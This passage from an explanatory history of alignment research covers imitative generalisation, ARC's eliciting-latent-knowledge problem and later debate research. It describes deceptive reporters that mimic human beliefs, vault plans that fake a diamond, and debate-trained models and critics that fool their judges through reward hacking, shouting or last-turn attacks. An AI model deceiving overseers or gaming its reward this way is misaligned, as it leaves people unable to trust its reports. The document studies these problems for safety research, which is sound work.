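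ln P(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures plausibility. The second adds up the probability that people following the instructions give to each correct label. The table shows how this might work with 200 photographs, if people following either rule always put 90% on the right label.

| Instruction | Fit to the photographs | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 200 × ln 0.9 ≈ −21.1 | 1 in 1,000, or −6.9 | −28.0 |
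| A husky is any dog in a snowy picture | 200 × ln 0.9 ≈ −21.1 | 1 in 1,000,000, or −13.8 | −34.9 |

The sensible instruction wins because people know that a breed's name usually depends on the dog, not the weather. They then use the winning instructions to label a sample from the second collection, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Because the sample includes huskies on grass, the model doesn't have to generalize from snow to grass on its own.

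The data can still outweigh human judgments of plausibility. The sensible instruction leads by 6.9 points in this example. With 1,000 photographs, the snow rule would overtake it by raising the probability of each correct label from 90% to 91%, a gain of 1,000 × ln(0.91 / 0.9) ≈ 11 points. This could happen if the collection included other wolf-like breeds, none of them photographed in snow.

People couldn't try every possible set of instructions, so Barnes proposed training models to predict their judgements. People would compare pairs of candidates instead of giving exact probabilities. If the instructions were long enough to fill a library, people could consult them with the help of debate or amplification.

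Debaters could then stop arguing about their own experience. To settle whether energy or forces work better on a certain type of problem, they would consult the instructions. A debate could end either in a step that the judge can check or in a lesson that people had already drawn from the data.

### Why the instructions were hard to write

The husky example works because someone can describe a husky in a sentence. Barnes didn't know how to represent everything a large model learns in a form that people can understand and a computer can search efficiently. She doubted that text would work for a subject like protein folding. The AI program AlphaFold makes accurate predictions about it, but nobody could easily put what the program has learned into words.

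Another option was to use a neural network with notes attached to its parts. The notes might label one group of artificial neurons as detecting pointed ears and another as detecting fluffy coats. Barnes compared this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find an ear from the brightness of individual pixels, while a ready-made ear detector would let the person skip that step. People could also check whether the "husky" output depended only on a snow detector and, if it did, mark the network down as implausible.

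But the notes have to be right, and people have to understand enough of the network to judge it. Otherwise the best instruction may be "copy the answers of this big neural network", which would fit the known photographs perfectly but give people no idea what the network will do on new ones.

Barnes told Filan that the researchers had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although Christiano was vaguely optimistic that something would. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of the proposal, describes how the researchers' views changed. Christiano at first imagined an enormous body of knowledge that another model would summarise for people. About a year later, he thought the instructions would have to reflect the structure of the original neural network. Irving wrote in April 2022 that the instructions would probably end up being the network's own weights, the numbers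 that training adjusts.

If so, people would again be inspecting a network and trying to work out what its parts mean. A network might predict the world very well without having any part that corresponds neatly to "dog".

### From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center

By April 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. Between late May and mid-June he published three posts that built on imitative generalisation. The title of the first, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, contained the distinction central to his next project. The third was about answering questions honestly when a model and a person understand the world differently.

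ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the new problem. Mark Xu had taken part in many of the OpenAI debates. ARC was about a year old, and *Consider trying the ELK contest* lists Xu and Christiano as its only members. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the report, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

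Barnes and Christiano wrote in December 2020 that debate might not be enough and that they were considering learning the prior. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that ARC had chosen to study eliciting latent knowledge because Christiano had explored possible obstacles to debate and amplification. He now thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked as well as anyone could hope. A footnote lists the obfuscated arguments write-up as one of nine examples of this earlier thinking.

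They also said Christiano had worried that training might produce a capable model with goals of its own. Imitative generalisation offered a way to learn what such a model would know without creating it. The method's most obvious weakness was that people might not be able to use that knowledge.

The claim that the obfuscated arguments problem in particular pushed Christiano towards eliciting latent knowledge is therefore an inference. The dates fit, as does the involvement of Xu, who had seen the debates first-hand. But imitative generalisation was also a response to the fear that models might have their own goals, and Christiano might have arrived at eliciting latent knowledge without the debate experiments.

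### A diamond that may not be there

Christiano and colleagues introduced their problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks, sensors and other machinery. For each possible plan, a model called the predictor predicts what the security camera would show. People watch the predicted videos, and the system chooses a plan whose video they like.

Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the model must have accounted for the fake or the screen somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

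An obvious approach is to add a "reporter" to the predictor and train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the training answers only for scenes they understand. Researchers hope that a reporter that answers correctly for these scenes will also answer correctly where people would have made a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person would believe after watching the video.

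| What happens | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It has gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | It has gone | "No" | "No" |
| The system swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last row separates them, and it can't be in the training data because people would label it wrongly. If it got in by accident, training would reward the human simulator for copying their mistake. The same would happen with any other labelling error.

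The researchers looked for a solution by playing a game. One person proposed a training method, and another tried to think of a possible model on which it would fail. A single believable failure was enough to reject the method, even if it might work on most models. They chose this strict test because they feared that a method that worked on today's models could suddenly fail on more capable ones. The game resembled the way Barnes and colleagues had treated their debate rules, but it didn't require experiments.

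One proposal was to let a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator would know about the tampering and could label it correctly. A reporter could still pass this test by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick a human could invent, but that reporter would fail on a trick that depended on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The next proposal was to improve people's understanding with AI assistants trained by debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods worked and the assistants were honest, but teaching people everything the predictor had learned might still take far more computation than training the predictor. A developer would then be tempted to use the predictor without the explanations.

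Imitative generalisation might avoid this drawback by searching directly for the best model that people could adopt. But the best model might describe only the positions of atoms, or use categories that people don't understand. Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to find the diamond in it.

They also considered penalising complexity to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, so the penalty might favour the translator. However, the translation may become more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human thinking does not. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which described learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and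 a person's as the core difficulty.

### Is this the same problem as obfuscated arguments?

In January 2022 Alex Ray, a reader of the ELK report, wondered why debate couldn't protect the diamond. He imagined two barristers, one arguing that people should approve the vault's plan and the other arguing that they shouldn't. If someone had put a screen in front of the camera, the second barrister could say so briefly, and people would easily understand. The first might reply with an obfuscated argument, but the judge could disbelieve any argument that was too confusing to follow.

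One reply from the ELK side was that the fact was simple, but the reason for believing it might not be. The predictor works because training made it good at predicting. To persuade a person that the diamond is in the room, a debater would have to show that the predictor represents the world accurately and that its representation implies the diamond is there. The debater may have no better evidence of that accuracy than the predictor's success on a huge amount of data, and debate can't handle this kind of knowledge well.

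Ray had also assumed that the system would choose which information to offer. In ELK, people choose the questions, and the model should report what it has worked out instead of inventing something. He said this cleared up his confusion.

His objection points to a real difference. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the mistake, even if one is honest, whereas in the vault the predictor has located the diamond and the difficulty is rewarding it for saying so. A solution to ELK therefore wouldn't help an honest debater find the wrong step among a thousand, but it might let people ask the debater whether the conclusion is true and trust the answer without going through the steps.

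### Debate research continued

Barnes and Christiano moved on from debate, but Irving and others kept working on it. In much of their later theoretical work, they tried to find the arguments for which debate can still work, an option Barnes and Christiano had set aside.

In prover-estimator debate, a set of rules from 2025, the two sides have different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

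In the toy shop debate, Alice falsely argues that the shop made a loss, and Bob knows that one of her two claims is wrong but not which. He can now give each claim a 50% chance instead of having to pick one. Alice then has to say whether each estimate is too high or too low. She doesn't have the monthly accounts either, so she will be right about half the time and, on average, gain nothing from the confusion she created.

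The same freedom lets Bob attack a sound argument. If an honest argument needs 60 independent claims, he can lower each probability from 99.9% to 99%, which cuts the chance that all of them are true from about 94% to 55%. Alice then has to win a dispute over a difference of less than one percentage point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes like these wouldn't overturn them.

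An honest Alice can always win if she finds a single stable argument made of subclaims she can settle. For example, if an AI system writes a large piece of software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that Bob's doubts about any one of them wouldn't matter much. Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with about as much computation as she uses, whether or not her argument is stable.

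Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability. They corrected it and joined the paper as authors, and the revised version of July 2026 includes the new definition.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work when it came out in June 2025 but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the hard part had always been telling them apart from honest arguments, and that the new rules didn't solve the examples from December 2020. It is also still unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

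Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which nobody could do properly in 2018. Brown-Cohen and Kenton described experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model provides the reward instead of a person. One model solved a problem, a second criticised the solution, and a third judged whether it was correct.

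Without the critic, the first model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. For example, if those methods had peaked at 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached 69%.

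The critic also fooled the judge by writing in capitals and bold type and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its visible criticism because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. Another team, using smaller models, reported in July 2026 that some of its critics first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving.

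These are the first real signs that debate can improve a model's answers in training when the model chooses what to defend. They are weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a critic can read a competition solution in full. The judges were also language models, and people would probably react differently to shouting.

### Where ELK stands

Christiano and colleagues were hopeful about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK had a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new ideas and published *ELK prize results* in March 2022.

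Some entries tried to expose a human simulator by testing whether it would help with other predictions about people, as a real model of human thinking should. ARC answered that training could produce a scrambled simulator. It would still give the answers a person would give about the diamond, but unscrambling it for any other purpose might be harder than building a new model of human thinking. Here too, the information needed to expose the deception would be present, but nobody could feasibly use it.

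Later research tried other approaches to the problem. One was mechanistic anomaly detection, the subject of a November 2022 post by Christiano listed on the topic page *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The idea is to notice when a model predicts a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. For example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the room. People could get a warning when the predictor predicts the same picture for another reason, without having to translate all of the predictor's knowledge.

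*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a project that uses real language models. The project builds on work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked inside a model for a signal that behaves like a belief. For example, the probabilities it gives to a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%. This method can find useful information without anyone labelling the statements as true or false. But a person's mistaken beliefs can be just as consistent, so the consistency test alone doesn't rule out a human simulator.

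In June 2025, Barnes still regarded ELK as a harder goal than fixing debate. She hoped for rules that could detect when debaters have a quick way of finding the faulty part of an argument, even if the judge has none. Such rules would let people trust more of the long, fragile arguments that debate now has to reject. They wouldn't achieve "full ELK", she wrote, because a model may know things that can't be supported by any argument a person could understand.
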